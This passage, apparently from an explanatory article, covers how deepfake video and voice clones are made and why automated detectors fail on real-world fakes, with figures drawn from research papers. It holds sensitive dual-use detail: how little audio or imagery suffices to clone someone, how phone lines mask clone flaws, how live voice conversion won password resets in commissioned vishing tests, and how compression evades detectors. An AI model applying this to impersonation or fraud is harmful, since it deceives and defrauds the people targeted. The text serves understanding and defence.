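| 1 | 55.6% / 10.33 | 79.3% / 8.58 |
| 3 | 72.3% / 10.14 | 87.4% / 7.23 |
| 5 | 73.6% / 9.95 | 91.6% / 6.39 |

Training with the fixed lip-sync discriminator produced accurate lip movements but sometimes left the mouth slightly blurred. Prajwal and colleagues added a second discriminator, trained alongside the generator as in a standard GAN, that assessed only image quality. This sharpened the picture but made the lip timing slightly less accurate.

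The fakes were better synchronized than genuine recordings on the automatic measure, which gave the genuine recordings an error of 6.74. This result reflects the limits of the measure more than the quality of the fakes, because human viewers disagreed. Fourteen evaluators rated the timing of the altered videos between 3.9 and 4.2 out of 5, compared with 4.8 for untouched ones. Altered videos with computer-generated speech, which a forger would often need, received the lowest ratings.

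Profile views were less of a problem than they are for face swaps. On a test set with more profile views, the timing error rose only from 6.39 to 6.65, and genuine videos showed a similar rise. A hand in front of the mouth is probably harder, since it falls in the area the network redraws. The method also leaves the rest of the face unchanged, so a person can speak a furious sentence with a relaxed forehead. Each frame is generated separately, so the network has no direct way to keep small details steady over a long take.

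### Video generators

All these methods start from existing footage or a photograph and change part of it. *DF40* (Yan, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a collection of 40 deepfake techniques, puts the synthesis of entire images in a separate group from swapping and reenactment. The video generators of 2025 and 2026 extend whole-image synthesis to moving scenes with sound. A user describes a scene and supplies a reference picture, and the model produces the person, the room, the movement and the speech together, without blending a new face into an existing frame.

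In September 2025, OpenAI released Sora 2, a model that generates video with synchronized dialogue and sound effects. The *Sora 2 System Card* (2025) lists the limits at launch. OpenAI blocked videos of real people unless those people had opted in through a feature for sharing their own likeness. It did not let users generate public figures from text, upload pictures of photorealistic people or alter existing videos. Downloads carried a moving watermark and signed data about where the file came from.

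OpenAI also tested its filters on thousands of prompts from testers who were trying to get around the rules. The filters stopped 98.4 percent of sexual content that used a person's likeness and wrongly blocked 2.4 percent of harmless videos in that category. They stopped 95.5 percent of political persuasion content. The results don't cover impersonation or fraud, although OpenAI's rules prohibited both.

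OpenAI later loosened these limits. According to *Creating with Sora safely*, users could upload photographs of family and friends if they attested that the people shown had agreed, so the depicted people no longer had to give consent themselves. OpenAI applied stricter filters to these videos and watermarked every one. The product closed on 26 April 2026, according to a notice on OpenAI's *Sora 2 is here* (2025).

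Since July 2026, Google's video editor, Google Vids, has been able to make an avatar from a single selfie and a short voice recording, but only of the account holder (Bonggolto, 2026, *Google Vids just became a far more capable video maker*). The editor runs on Gemini Omni, a model that Google DeepMind advertises as able to "create anything from anything" (*Gemini Omni*). The restriction is a matter of policy, since a network that can animate one person's selfie can animate another's.

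Other companies have acted under pressure. In July 2026 the Hollywood talent agency CAA called on Meta to protect people's likenesses better in its new image generator, according to Ray (2026), in *CAA Calls on Meta to Tighten Muse AI Likeness Protections*. ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, angered American film studios with one version of its video generator, and the next version blocked deepfakes of Tom Cruise and Brad Pitt, as PlayGround.ru's *Seedance 2.5 начал блокировать создание дипфейков Круза и Питта* reported in Russian. Most people don't have agencies and studios to complain for them, as film stars do. Company filters also don't apply to models that people run on their own computers, such as the downloadable ones that *Deepfakes on Demand* counted.

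Clip length is still a constraint. *Google announces Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash* (Oberoi, 2026) reports that a November 2026 update to Gemini Omni raised the maximum to 15 seconds. A longer scene needs several clips, and the person has to look and sound the same in all of them. Google also promised steadier visuals, closer adherence to reference images and more natural speech, which suggests the previous version fell short in these areas.

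### What a forger needs now

The table shows how much material of the depicted person each method required.

| Method | Material of the person depicted | Training for each new person | Described by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face swap, 2017–18 | A collection of photographs | Several days | Afchar and colleagues |
| One-photo swap | One photograph | None | Li and colleagues |
| Earlier reenactment | Up to hours of labelled video | Yes | Siarohin and colleagues |
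| Reenactment, 2020 | One photograph | None | Siarohin and colleagues |
| Lip synchronization, 2017 | A few hours of video | Yes | Prajwal and colleagues |
| Lip synchronization, 2019 | One hour, then about five minutes | Yes | Prajwal and colleagues |
| Lip synchronization, 2020 | Only the clip to be altered | None | Prajwal and colleagues |
| Personal avatar, 2026 | One selfie and a short voice recording | None by the user | Bonggolto |

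Much of this reduction is possible because the newer networks learn from video of strangers. They still need a great deal of it, but researchers train a network once and then publish it. A method that needs only a single photograph of the victim can be used on anyone with a social media profile, not just on people such as presidents and actors, who appear in hours of footage.

The skill required has also fallen. Li and colleagues describe a system from before deep learning that required users to mark facial features and hairlines by hand. The first deepfakes did not need this step, but their makers still had to gather suitable pictures and wait days to see whether the training had worked. Google's editor accepts instructions in plain language. Some swapping networks are now small enough to run on phones, and one runs on a microcontroller, the kind of chip found in household appliances.

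*Rent your face for AI dramas?* (Li, 2026) describes Chinese platforms that license ordinary people's faces for AI-made short dramas and advertisements. Applicants upload a few photographs (close-ups from the front and side, and full-body shots from the front, side and back), verify their identity and sign an authorization. The right to use an ordinary face in one short video can cost about 100 yuan, or $15.

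## How a voice is cloned

Voice cloning supplies the speech for forged phone calls and for lip-synced videos, in which the mouth is made to match the speech. Some cloning programs read typed text aloud in the target's voice (text-to-speech). Others change a speaker's voice into the target's while keeping the words (voice conversion).

### From text to sound

According to *HiFi-GAN* (Kong, Kim and Bae, 2020), most neural text-to-speech systems at the time worked in two stages. The first network turned the text into a spectrogram, a table that gives the strength of each frequency band at each moment. The second, the vocoder, turned the spectrogram into a waveform, the list of values that drives a loudspeaker.

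Google's Tacotron 2, described in *Natural TTS Synthesis by Conditioning WaveNet on Mel Spectrogram Predictions* (Shen, Pang and colleagues, 2017), followed this plan. Its first network predicts the spectrogram one frame at a time from the text and the frames it has already made. Each frame covers 50 milliseconds of sound in 80 frequency bands. The bands follow the mel scale, which imitates human hearing, so they are narrow at low frequencies, which matter most for understanding speech, and wide at the high frequencies of hissing consonants. Raters gave the result 4.53 out of 5, against 4.58 for professional recordings. But Shen and colleagues trained the system on 24.6 hours of one woman's speech, and it could speak only in her voice.

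### The speaker embedding

*Transfer Learning from Speaker Verification to Multispeaker Text-To-Speech Synthesis* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) removed the need for hours of recordings by adding a third network, the speaker encoder. The encoder turns a clip of speech into a speaker embedding, a list of 256 numbers that represents whose voice it is. Face-swapping programs use identity embeddings in the same way.

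Jia and colleagues trained the encoder to tell whether two clips came from the same person, using 36 million clips from 18,000 people. Training pushes up the similarity between embeddings a and b when they come from one speaker and pushes it down when they don't:

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

One voice-cloning method uses an encoder, a network that turns a clip of speech into a list of numbers called an embedding. The encoder is trained to give clips of the same person similar embeddings, as measured by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. Because one person's clips contain different words and background noise, the embedding has to capture what stays constant, such as pitch range and the resonances of the throat and mouth. A second network then generates speech from the embedding and the text. Neither network needs further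 training for a new person, so a few seconds of speech are enough to clone a voice.

The first results sounded human but only roughly like the target. For people outside the training data, raters scored the similarity between clone and person at 3.28 out of 5. Two real clips of one person scored 4.67, and clips of two different people of the same sex scored 2.25, so the clones scored slightly below the midpoint. Jia and colleagues suggested that the clones lost nuances such as the speaker's characteristic rhythm and melody.

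### Why vocoders are hard to build

HiFi-GAN's spectrograms have one frame for every 256 audio samples. At 24,000 samples a second, one second of speech has 24,000 / 256 = 93.75 frames. Each frame has 80 frequency bands, so the vocoder must reconstruct 24,000 samples from 7,500 numbers.

The spectrogram also omits phase, the point each wave has reached in its cycle. A 200 Hz tone repeats every 120 samples. Shifting it by 60 samples turns every peak into a trough but leaves the spectrogram essentially unchanged. The vocoder must generate phases that match between neighbouring stretches of sound. Otherwise, the waves partly cancel and the voice sounds rough or hollow.

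Tacotron 2 used a version of WaveNet, a vocoder that produces audio one sample at a time, each depending on the ones before. The quality was high, but the process was very slow. Kong and colleagues timed a public version at about 70 samples a second on a graphics processor, so one second of speech took more than five minutes to compute.

### GAN vocoders

HiFi-GAN produces all the samples in parallel. Its generator starts from a spectrogram instead of random numbers and stretches it 256-fold to the length of the waveform. Two groups of discriminators then compare the result with real recordings. One group examines the waveform at full detail and in two smoothed versions. The other has five small networks, which examine every 2nd, 3rd, 5th, 7th and 11th sample respectively.

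The spacing matters because voiced speech consists of repeating waves. At 22,050 samples a second, a 4,410 Hz tone repeats every five samples, so every fifth sample should have the same value. A network that receives only those samples can easily detect an irregularity that would be hard to find in the whole waveform. Kong and colleagues chose prime numbers for the spacings so that the five networks would overlap as little as possible. Quality fell significantly when they removed these five networks, but only slightly when they removed the other group.

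The generator's loss combines three terms:

loss = adversarial loss + 2 × feature loss + 45 × spectrogram loss

The spectrogram loss compares the spectrograms of the fake and the real recording, and the feature loss compares the discriminators' internal activations for the two. Because a spectrogram doesn't record phase, the generator has to learn to produce the correct phase from the discriminators' feedback.

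Raters gave HiFi-GAN 4.36, WaveNet 4.02 and real speech 4.45, and HiFi-GAN ran 168 times faster than real time. The test covered only the vocoder, which received spectrograms of real recordings by the speaker it had trained on. Spectrograms that a network predicts from text are smoother than real ones, and this mismatch lowers the quality of the speech. When given predicted spectrograms in Shen and colleagues' tests, a vocoder trained on real ones scored 4.36 and a vocoder trained on predicted ones scored 4.53.

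*Conditional Variational Autoencoder with Adversarial Learning for End-to-End Text-to-Speech* (Kim, Kong and Son, 2021) introduced VITS, which avoids the mismatch by training both stages as one model. During training, an encoder compresses a real recording into a sequence of hidden variables, and a HiFi-GAN generator rebuilds the sound from them. A second encoder learns to predict the same variables from the text, and training penalizes the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two encoders' distributions. After training, the program discards the first encoder, predicts the hidden variables from the text and turns them into sound. VITS also draws the length of each speech sound at random from a learned distribution, so the same sentence has a different rhythm each time. Adding a speaker embedding lets one model speak in many voices.

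### Speech as tokens

Newer systems process speech much as a chatbot processes text. *Neural Codec Language Models are Zero-Shot Text to Speech Synthesizers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes one from Microsoft called VALL-E. VALL-E begins with a neural codec, a network that compresses sound into codes and rebuilds it. The codec divides each second into 75 steps and describes each step with eight codes, each one of 1,024 possible values. The first code gives a rough version of the sound, and each later code corrects some of the remaining error. A code carries 10 bits, so a second of speech takes 75 × 8 × 10 = 6,000 bits, compared with 384,000 for the original waveform.

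To clone a voice, VALL-E gives a language model the transcript of a three-second sample, the new text, and the sample's first-layer codes, as if the model had just produced them. The model predicts the next code, adds it to the sequence and repeats. A second network fills in the other seven codes for each step. The most likely continuation of a recording is more speech by the same person in the same surroundings, and VALL-E reproduced the echo and emotion of its samples.

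When Wang and colleagues withheld the voice sample from the first model, the words stayed just as accurate, with a word error rate of 5.9 percent, but the speaker similarity score fell from 0.585 to 0.236. With the sample, raters scored similarity at 4.38 out of 5, against 4.5 for real speech and 3.45 for the best earlier system. That is a large improvement, though the test used only six raters and 40 audiobook sentences.

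Wang and colleagues trained VALL-E on 60,000 hours of English speech. Qwen3-TTS, a free model from the Chinese company Alibaba, was trained on over 5 million hours of speech in ten languages, according to the *Qwen3-TTS Technical Report* (2026). Like VALL-E, it can clone a voice from three seconds of audio, but it uses fewer codes to represent speech. Its smaller version produces its first sound after 97 milliseconds.

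| Form of one second of speech | Numbers |
|---|---|
| Waveform at 24,000 samples a second | 24,000 |
| Spectrogram, 80 bands, one frame per 256 samples | 7,500 |
| VALL-E: 75 steps of 8 codes | 600 |
| Qwen3-TTS, fast version: 12.5 steps of 16 codes | 200 |

This approach still uses GANs. The Qwen team trained the fast version's codec against a discriminator. In another version, a model related to diffusion models generates the spectrogram, and a GAN vocoder then turns it into audio.

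Voice cloning no longer needs a data center. Clark, Mejjoute and colleagues (2026) released a model, described in *ZONOS3-Mini Technical Report*, that clones voices in real time on a laptop or smartphone. *Adding Voice Cloning to Text-to-Audio-Video Models* (2026) reports that a model that generates video and sound could clone voices from a short recording after the addition of one layer and fairly brief training.

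Longer samples help only up to a point. In tests of a Turkish system, *Alania-2* (2026) found that similarity rose from 0.56 with five seconds of speech to between 0.64 and 0.67 with 20 to 30 seconds. With a full minute of speech, the system got nearly half the characters wrong.

### Live voice conversion

Text-to-speech suits a recorded message better than a conversation, because somebody has to type each reply. Voice conversion avoids the typing by altering a person's speech to sound like the target. *Conan* (Zhang, Tian and Duan, 2025) describes a typical design. One network extracts the content of the incoming speech, another extracts the target's vocal characteristics from a sample, and a vocoder based on HiFi-GAN produces the new audio.

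The main constraint on live voice conversion is delay, because the converter must collect a short chunk of speech and process it before playing the result. *MeanVC* (2025) describes a system that uses 160-millisecond chunks and needs 0.322 seconds of computing per second of speech on one core of an ordinary processor. Each chunk therefore takes 160 × 0.322 = 51.5 milliseconds to process, for a total delay of about 212 milliseconds. Shorter chunks reduce the delay but give the network less sound to work from, which is one reason why *X-VC* (Zheng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) calls high fidelity and low delay difficult to achieve together. The *X-VC* system converts the codec's compressed representation in a single step.

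*SynthVC* (Guo, Ning and colleagues, 2025) reduced the delay in voice conversion to 77 milliseconds. Almost no recordings exist of two people speaking the same sentence with identical timing, so the researchers used an existing converter to create such pairs and trained a faster network on them. *Zero-VC* (2026) describes a converter that doesn't wait for upcoming sound, while similar systems wait for 40 to 60 milliseconds of it. These figures exclude computing time, so they can't be compared with SynthVC's.

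The security firm NCC Group has used live voice conversion on real calls in tests that its clients commissioned. Alobera, López and Lasa report in *Realtime AI-Supported Voice Conversion (Deepfake) and its applications on Vishing* that minutes of public recordings and a laptop with a modest graphics processor were enough for a working demonstration. The callers obtained confidential information and password resets. The firm sells such tests and published no success rate, so its account shows that the method can work but not how often it does. By September 2025, when it published the account, the firm had found no system that could convert voice and video together at the same quality, partly because the two were hard to synchronize.

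### Where cloning breaks

In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) found that listeners took a clone and the real person for the same speaker about 80 percent of the time. Some developers claim more, such as "human parity" in the title of the *VALL-E 2* paper (2024). Such claims are mostly based on clean, read speech. In *Beyond the Benchmark*, Baroudi, Labrak and colleagues (2026) tested four cloning systems on audiobooks, meetings, acted emotional dialogue and air-traffic radio. The type of speech explained 63 percent of the variation in the systems' scores, and the choice of system only 15 percent.

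Emotional speech scored worst on timing and pitch, which are hard to copy from a short sample. Afterwards, all three listeners in the study said an unnaturally steady speaking rate had given clones away, and two found the clones emotionally flat. *dots.tts Technical Report* (2026) found a similar weakness using an AI judge. In comparisons on emotional speech against a fixed reference system, dots.tts clones won 64 to 73 percent, while commercial systems with carefully tuned built-in voices won 87 to 96 percent. The version that followed the text more accurately was less expressive.

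Systems clone accents less accurately when their training data contains few of them. Jia and colleagues trained their encoder only on North American speech, and attributed to this some of the similarity lost when cloning a mostly British set of speakers. VALL-E also did worse on varied accents, scoring 3.81 for similarity against 4.29 for real speech. But voices that are rare in the training data are not always cloned less accurately. In *No-Shot Text-to-Speech*, Francis, Netzorg and colleagues (2026) tested six systems on the voices of queer and transgender speakers, which speech collections underrepresent. Listeners found that two systems cloned these voices less closely than other voices and three cloned them more closely.

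Programs often generate long speech in pieces. The Alania-2 team tried basing each piece on the end of the previous one, which reduced errors in the words, but the voice drifted from piece to piece. The Qwen team reports word error rates below 3 percent on texts of up to 2,000 words, but it tested a voice it had specially trained the model to use, and word error rates don't measure drift in the voice.

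Poor samples also cause failures. Background noise 12 decibels below the speech, about a quarter of its amplitude, made Alania-2 skip 29 to 49 percent of the words. When Baroudi and colleagues changed one word in each sample's transcript, the share of Qwen3-TTS outputs they flagged for repeated or invented words rose from 1.1 to 14.4 percent. The wrong word sometimes appeared in the new speech, usually near the beginning, as one might expect from a model that treats the sample as the start of its own output.

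### What a phone line hides

Traditional phone lines carry only frequencies between 300 and 3,400 Hz, according to *Bandwidth Extension of Narrowband Speech for Low Bit-Rate Wideband Coding* (Valin and Lefebvre, 2016). A cloning system that produces 24,000 samples a second can generate frequencies up to 12,000 Hz, so a phone call removes most of that range, along with any flaws in the removed frequencies. For example, vocoders can leave thin, unnatural tones when they stretch their input. *Toward Interpretable Speech Deepfake Detection using Artifact-Specific Experts and Calibrated Detection Scores* (2026) simulates these tones between 1,000 and 8,000 Hz, so a phone call would remove many of them but not all.

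Detection software loses these clues too. *SONAR* (2025) reports that its detector's error rate rose from about 6 percent on audio with 16,000 samples a second toward 50 percent, the rate expected from guessing, at 4,000. Phone audio, at 8,000, falls in between.

A phone line removes many of a cloned voice's defects but keeps much of its resemblance to the target. *Where Does Timbre Hide?* (2026) found that the strongest information about who is speaking lies in low and middle frequencies, and that frequencies above a point between 4,000 and 8,000 Hz add little. *The Voice on the Line* (2026) measured a constant background noise on calls, which can cover the unnatural silence around a clone. Internet calls hide a clone's defects less well because they often carry a wider range of frequencies.

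*A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) lists pitch, pauses, the bursts of consonants such as "t", audible breath and sound quality among the cues listeners can use to recognize a cloned voice. A phone line dulls the bursts, breath and sound quality, but listeners can still hear pitch, pauses, flat emotion and slow replies. In a live conversation, listeners can also make unexpected demands. *PITCH* (2024) found that audio challenges during a call degraded cloned voices enough to help both people and software recognize them.

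## How automated detectors work and why they fail on new fakes

Detectors are programs that look for traces that generators leave in recordings. They can measure single pixels, compare neighboring frames and pick up faint regularities in a voice. They often work very well in the laboratory but much worse on the fakes people come across online.

### The traces that generators leave

Some detectors look for the join around a swapped face, where sharpness, color and noise usually change a little. In *Why Does Deepfake Detection Fail in the Real World?*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured detection accuracy of 93.7 percent on fakes from DeepFaceLab, which generates only the face area. Accuracy was 81.8 and 79.3 percent on fakes from two programs that generate the face and background together, which leaves no join to find.

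Enlarging an image leaves another trace. Most image generators, like StyleGAN, start from a small grid and double its size several times, filling in new pixels from old ones. Suppose a generator enlarges the row 10, 20, 30, 40 by copying each value, which gives 10, 10, 20, 20, 30, 30, 40, 40. The differences between neighbors are 0, 10, 0, 10, 0, 10, 0. Later layers smooth this out, but a weak alternation can remain. Viewers would not notice it, but it shows up as a peak at one fineness in a Fourier transform, which splits an image into patterns of different fineness. A detector called NPR looks for the same trace by comparing each pixel with its neighbors.

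Detectors can also compare video frames, since skin texture or the edge of the hair can flicker when a program generates each frame separately. The newest video generators produce many frames together, so their videos probably flicker less.

Lip movements can reveal some altered speech, because sounds such as "p" and "b" require a closed mouth at an exact moment. A network that scores how well lips and sound match can detect these fakes. But genuine dubbed films also have mismatched lips, and the lip-synced fakes of Prajwal and colleagues scored better than real recordings on an automatic measure of timing. Synthetic speech has other flaws, including thin extra tones, sound waves that do not line up from one moment to the next, and silences that are too clean.

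### How a classifier learns

Most detectors learn their own rules instead of relying on a programmer to write one for each of these traces. Developers collect files, label each one real or fake, and train a network to give fakes a high score and real files a low one. The discriminator in a GAN also learns to tell real from fake, but the generator keeps changing in response.

Most developers now start with a large network that has already learned to represent ordinary pictures or speech, and either add a small classifier or retrain the whole network. *LOGER* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of this kind that came second in a 2026 detection contest. It averages the results of five models. Three score the whole picture, and two score it patch by patch and use only the highest-scoring tenth of patches, because a small forgery can disappear in an average of them all. Suppose a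 picture has 100 patches, each scored positive for fake or negative for real. If five forged patches score 8 and the other 95 score −1, the average is −0.55, and the picture passes as real. The average of the ten highest scores is (5 × 8 − 5 × 1) / 10 = 3.5, which points clearly to a fake.

A detector can learn any difference that separates the real files from the fakes in its training data, including accidental ones. If the collectors saved the real photographs as compressed JPEG files and the fakes without compression, a network can score well by recognizing compression. Researchers call this shortcut learning. Miyachi and Uys (2026), in *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection*, give the example of GenImage, a widely used collection of AI images, where later analysis found that differences in compression and resolution had distorted the results. A detector that has learned such a shortcut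 performs well on files from the same source as its training data but poorly on files from other sources.

### What AUC measures, and what it leaves out

Researchers usually compare detectors by AUC, the chance that a detector scores a random fake as more suspicious than a random real item. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Suppose three fakes score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and three real clips score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2. The first fake outscores all three real clips and the other two fakes outscore two each. The fake therefore scores higher in seven of the nine possible pairs, so the AUC is 7/9, or 0.78.

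AUC measures only how well a detector ranks fakes above real clips. Users must also choose a threshold, the score above which the detector flags a clip. At a threshold of 0.5, the detector in this example catches two of the three fakes and wrongly flags one of the three real clips. If every fake scored 0.4 and every real clip 0.3, the AUC would be a perfect 1, but the detector would catch no fakes at that threshold.

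A good AUC also does not guarantee that most alarms are right. That depends on the base rate, the share of all items checked that really are fake. Suppose a platform checks 100,000 clips, of which 100 are fake, with a detector that catches 90 percent of fakes and wrongly flags 10 percent of real clips. The detector catches 90 fakes. It also flags 10 percent of the 99,900 real clips, which is 9,990. Of its 10,080 alarms, 90 are right, or 0.9 percent. In general,

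share of alarms that are right = b × c / (b × c + (1 − b) × f)

where b is the base rate, c the share of fakes caught and f the share of real items wrongly flagged. The table applies this to detectors that catch 90 percent of fakes.

| Base rate | Alarms that are right, 10% of real clips flagged | Alarms that are right, 1% of real clips flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.9% | 8.3% |
| 1% | 8.3% | 47.6% |
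| 10% | 50.0% | 90.9% |
| 50% | 90.0% | 98.9% |

Even at the lowest base rate, an alarm makes a clip nine times as likely to be fake. But for half the platform's alarms to be right, the detector could flag only 90 of the 99,900 real clips, or 0.09 percent. Many test collections contain roughly as many fakes as real items, which corresponds to the bottom row. A fact-checker who receives only suspicious clips may see a similar mix, but a platform that scans every upload does not.

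### From the 2020 challenge to Deepfake-Eval-2024

An early test showed that detectors can lose accuracy on new videos. In 2020 Facebook organized the Deepfake Detection Challenge, which used a collection of about 128,000 videos, most of them fake. The leading entry's accuracy fell to about 65 percent on videos the contestants had no access to. About half of those videos came from the internet, and the rest were unseen footage of the project's own actors.

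Chandra and colleagues built Deepfake-Eval-2024 because they found that existing test collections no longer resembled the fakes in circulation. It contains 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images from 88 websites and in 52 languages, although 78.7 percent of the material is in English. Most of it came from people who sent suspicious items to TrueMedia.org, a nonprofit detection service, and some came from posts that X users had marked as possibly manipulated. The collection therefore consists of disputed material, which is probably harder to judge than an average upload. The team tested nine freely available detectors on it, then retrained each on 60 percent of the collection and tested it again on the rest. The table gives the AUC at each stage.

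| Medium | Detector | On its original test data | On Deepfake-Eval-2024 | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video | GenConViT | 0.96 | 0.63 | 0.82 |
| Video | FTCN | 0.87 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| Video | Styleflow | 0.95 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| Audio | AASIST | 1.00 | 0.43 | 0.91 |
| Audio | RawNet2 | 0.99 | 0.53 | 0.88 |
| Audio | P3 | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Image | UFD | 0.94 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Image | DistilDIRE | 0.99 | 0.52 | 0.56 |
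| Image | NPR | 0.98 | 0.53 | 0.73 |

Other papers often repeat the headline result that AUC fell by 50 percent for video, 48 percent for audio and 45 percent for images. These are percentages of the starting AUC, not percentage points. The audio detectors' average AUC fell from 0.997 on their original data to 0.513 on the new collection, or 48 percent, and the image detectors' fell from 0.970 to 0.537, or 45 percent. The video detectors' average fell from 0.927 to 0.547, which is 41 percent, not 50.

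The corrected figure is not reassuring, because an AUC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. The video detectors' advantage over guessing shrank from 0.427 to 0.047, a loss of 89 percent. By the same calculation, the image detectors lost 92 percent of their advantage and the audio detectors 97 percent.

Commercial detectors did better than free ones. Chandra and colleagues tested the December 2024 versions of 22 models from seven companies, and kept the results anonymous because their contracts required it. The best product for each medium was 78 percent accurate on video, 89 percent on audio and 82 percent on images. The best free detectors reached 75, 86 and 69 percent after retraining, so for video and audio the companies' main advantage may be better training data. Of the images that the best image product flagged, 99 percent were fake, but it missed 29 percent of the fakes.

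The team estimated, without testing it directly, that human experts would be right at least 90 percent of the time. Its lead rechecked a tenth of the items and disagreed with the first label on 6.6 percent of the videos, 7.9 percent of the audio and 9 percent of the images. These rates may understate labeling errors, because both people could be wrong about the same item and the team had already removed the items it could not settle. Its experts also searched for original recordings and fact-checkers' articles, which the detectors could not do. For audio without a traceable source, they accepted a recording as fake only if at least two commercial detectors agreed, which probably inflates the audio results.

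### Why detectors miss new fakes

Unfamiliar generators account for part of the failure. Li, Xu and Chen (2026), in *VIGIL*, trained their detector on fakes from only three older generators and tested it on fakes increasingly unlike those. Accuracy was 98.6 percent on new faces from the same three generators, 96.7 percent on related generators, and 95.5 percent on entirely different ones, including Sora 2 and Google's Veo 3. It fell to 89.5 percent on real photographs with small AI edits and 86.0 percent on material from social media and other uncontrolled sources. Their detector was the best of the methods they compared. Local edits and the condition of files online reduced its accuracy more than new generators did.

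Changes to a file after its creation can greatly reduce a detector's accuracy. DeepFake-MIX, a collection Yang and colleagues published in November 2026, combines the output of 26 forgery methods with clips from TikTok, YouTube and three Chinese platforms. One detector, LAA-Net, was 99 percent accurate on an older collection but only 69 percent accurate on the social media clips. Such clips carry logos, subtitles, stickers and the scrolling viewer comments popular on Chinese sites. When Yang and colleagues added these to older test videos, a standard detector's score fell from 99.8 percent to 65.8 percent with logos, 72.6 percent with subtitles and 82.0 percent with scrolling comments.

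Beauty filters increase errors in both directions. Heavy skin smoothing raised the share of real faces that the detector classified as fake from 27.1 to 39.3 percent. Heavy brightening raised the share of fakes that it classified as real from 21.7 to 35.0 percent. Since many people retouch ordinary selfies, classifying real faces as fake would affect many innocent users.

Compression destroys evidence more directly. JPEG makes files smaller by discarding fine detail, including the alternating pattern that enlarging leaves behind. Resizing breaks up the same pattern by blending neighboring pixels. In tests by Li and colleagues, the detector C2P-CLIP fell from 72.2 percent accuracy to 52.8 percent, close to guessing, after only light JPEG compression. Some other detectors lost little accuracy. DDA fell from 88.8 to 85.2 percent under stronger compression, though heavy blur reduced its accuracy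 to 77.8 percent. The damage therefore depends on which traces a detector has learned. Forgers can also deliberately degrade or alter a file to hide its traces.

Detectors also struggle with media that are only partly fake. On Deepfake-Eval-2024, accuracy was 31 percent lower for videos in which only some of the faces were fake. Background music, which forgers often add, lowered the accuracy of retrained audio detectors by about 18 percent. Miyachi and Uys found a related problem with real photographs that software had partly filled in. Their detector almost always ranked these images as more likely to be fake than real ones, with AUCs of about 0.98 and above. But at the usual threshold it caught only 41 to 53 percent of those from the four hardest programs, because the small edits raised the scores but often not enough to cross it.

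Researchers might have noticed these weaknesses sooner with harder test collections. In a June 2026 audit, *What Do Deepfake Benchmarks Measure?*, Pagon, Shen and colleagues took large networks trained on ordinary video, pictures and speech, left them unchanged, and added a simple classifier that only takes a weighted sum of the networks' outputs. On a collection of AI-generated videos, this classifier reached an AUC of 0.885, compared with 0.898 for the best purpose-built detector, and outperformed eight of the ten leading detectors. On face videos, it scored 0.797, compared with 0.830 for the best specialist detector.

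Pagon and colleagues concluded that scores on such collections mostly reflect a general grasp of what video or speech is like, and are a poor measure of skill at spotting forgery. But Wu and colleagues note that general networks also beat purpose-built detectors on fakes from circulation, so these networks may have learned something useful about what real recordings look like. The audit does not establish which reading is right, but it shows that a high score on these collections is weak evidence that a specialist detector has learned anything special.

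The audit also found that the average hides wide differences between generators. The simple video classifier, trained on fakes from a single generator, had an AUC of 1.00 on that generator and 0.63 on another, Wan. Fakes that resembled the training fakes were easier to catch, so a collection full of similar generators can make a detector look more general than it is.

### How far retraining closes the gap

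Retraining on fresh examples raised AASIST from 0.43 to 0.91 and the best video detector from 0.63 to 0.82, as the last column of the Deepfake-Eval-2024 table shows. It did not help UFD, which has a single trainable layer and ended up labelling everything fake. Retraining shrank the accuracy gap on diffusion-generated videos from 21.3 to 5.4 percent, but the gap on videos with changes outside the face, such as altered objects, grew from 17.4 to 35.5 percent. Yang and colleagues report that training on DeepFake-MIX made detectors about 10 percent more accurate on other material, and that adding logos and subtitles to the training videos raised accuracy by about 5 percent.

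A detector retrained once will go out of date again. Miyachi and Uys work for BitMind, a company that tries to avoid this with a permanent contest. Some participants earn money by submitting detectors, and others by producing fakes, earning more when their fakes get past the current detectors. This resembles GAN training, with people and companies in place of the two networks. BitMind builds its product from the winning detectors.

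To measure the benefit, Miyachi and Uys tested versions of the product from different dates on the same fakes from recent generators. On images, the AUC rose from 0.842 for the November 2025 version to 0.891 for January 2026 and 0.902 for April. On video, it rose from 0.864 to 0.904 and then 0.936. Five months of updates closed 38 percent of the gap to a perfect score on images and 53 percent on video. The later versions had trained on other output from some of the same generators, so the test measures how quickly the company catches up, not how well its detector works on fakes from generators it has not seen.

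A second test addressed that question more directly by running the April version on fakes from late June and early July. That version caught 92.3 percent of the images and 80.0 percent of the videos. The set contained no real media, so the test couldn't measure false alarms.

The product looks weakest when false alarms must be rare. On the Deepfake-Eval-2024 videos it had an AUC of 0.822, slightly above the best commercial product in the original study. But with a threshold that flags 1 percent of real videos, it caught 24 percent of the fakes. At these rates, a platform with 100 fakes among 100,000 clips would catch 24 of them and wrongly flag 999 real clips, so about 2 percent of the flagged clips would be fake. On images, it caught 58 percent of the fakes at the same false-alarm rate. Miyachi and Uys deserve credit for publishing these figures about their own product, and they also cite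 an independent audit that found it missed many fakes in practice.

More training data will probably help less and less. Wu and colleagues cite research in which the error rate fell as a power of the variety of the training data, which means each doubling of variety removes the same fraction of the remaining error. If that fraction were a tenth, going from 10 to 20 sources would cut a 20 percent error rate to 18 percent. Cutting it to 16.2 percent would take 20 more sources, and the next cut of a tenth would take another 40.

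### Commercial services and chatbots

*VendorBench-100* (Deshmukh, Rashidunnabi and colleagues, July 2026) compared commercial detection services, free detectors and chatbots on the same 100 images, 79 fake and 21 real, chosen to be difficult. The median AUC was 0.900 for five commercial services, 0.632 for seven chatbot models and 0.566 for 24 free detectors. One free detector, DRCT, reached 0.866 and beat every chatbot.

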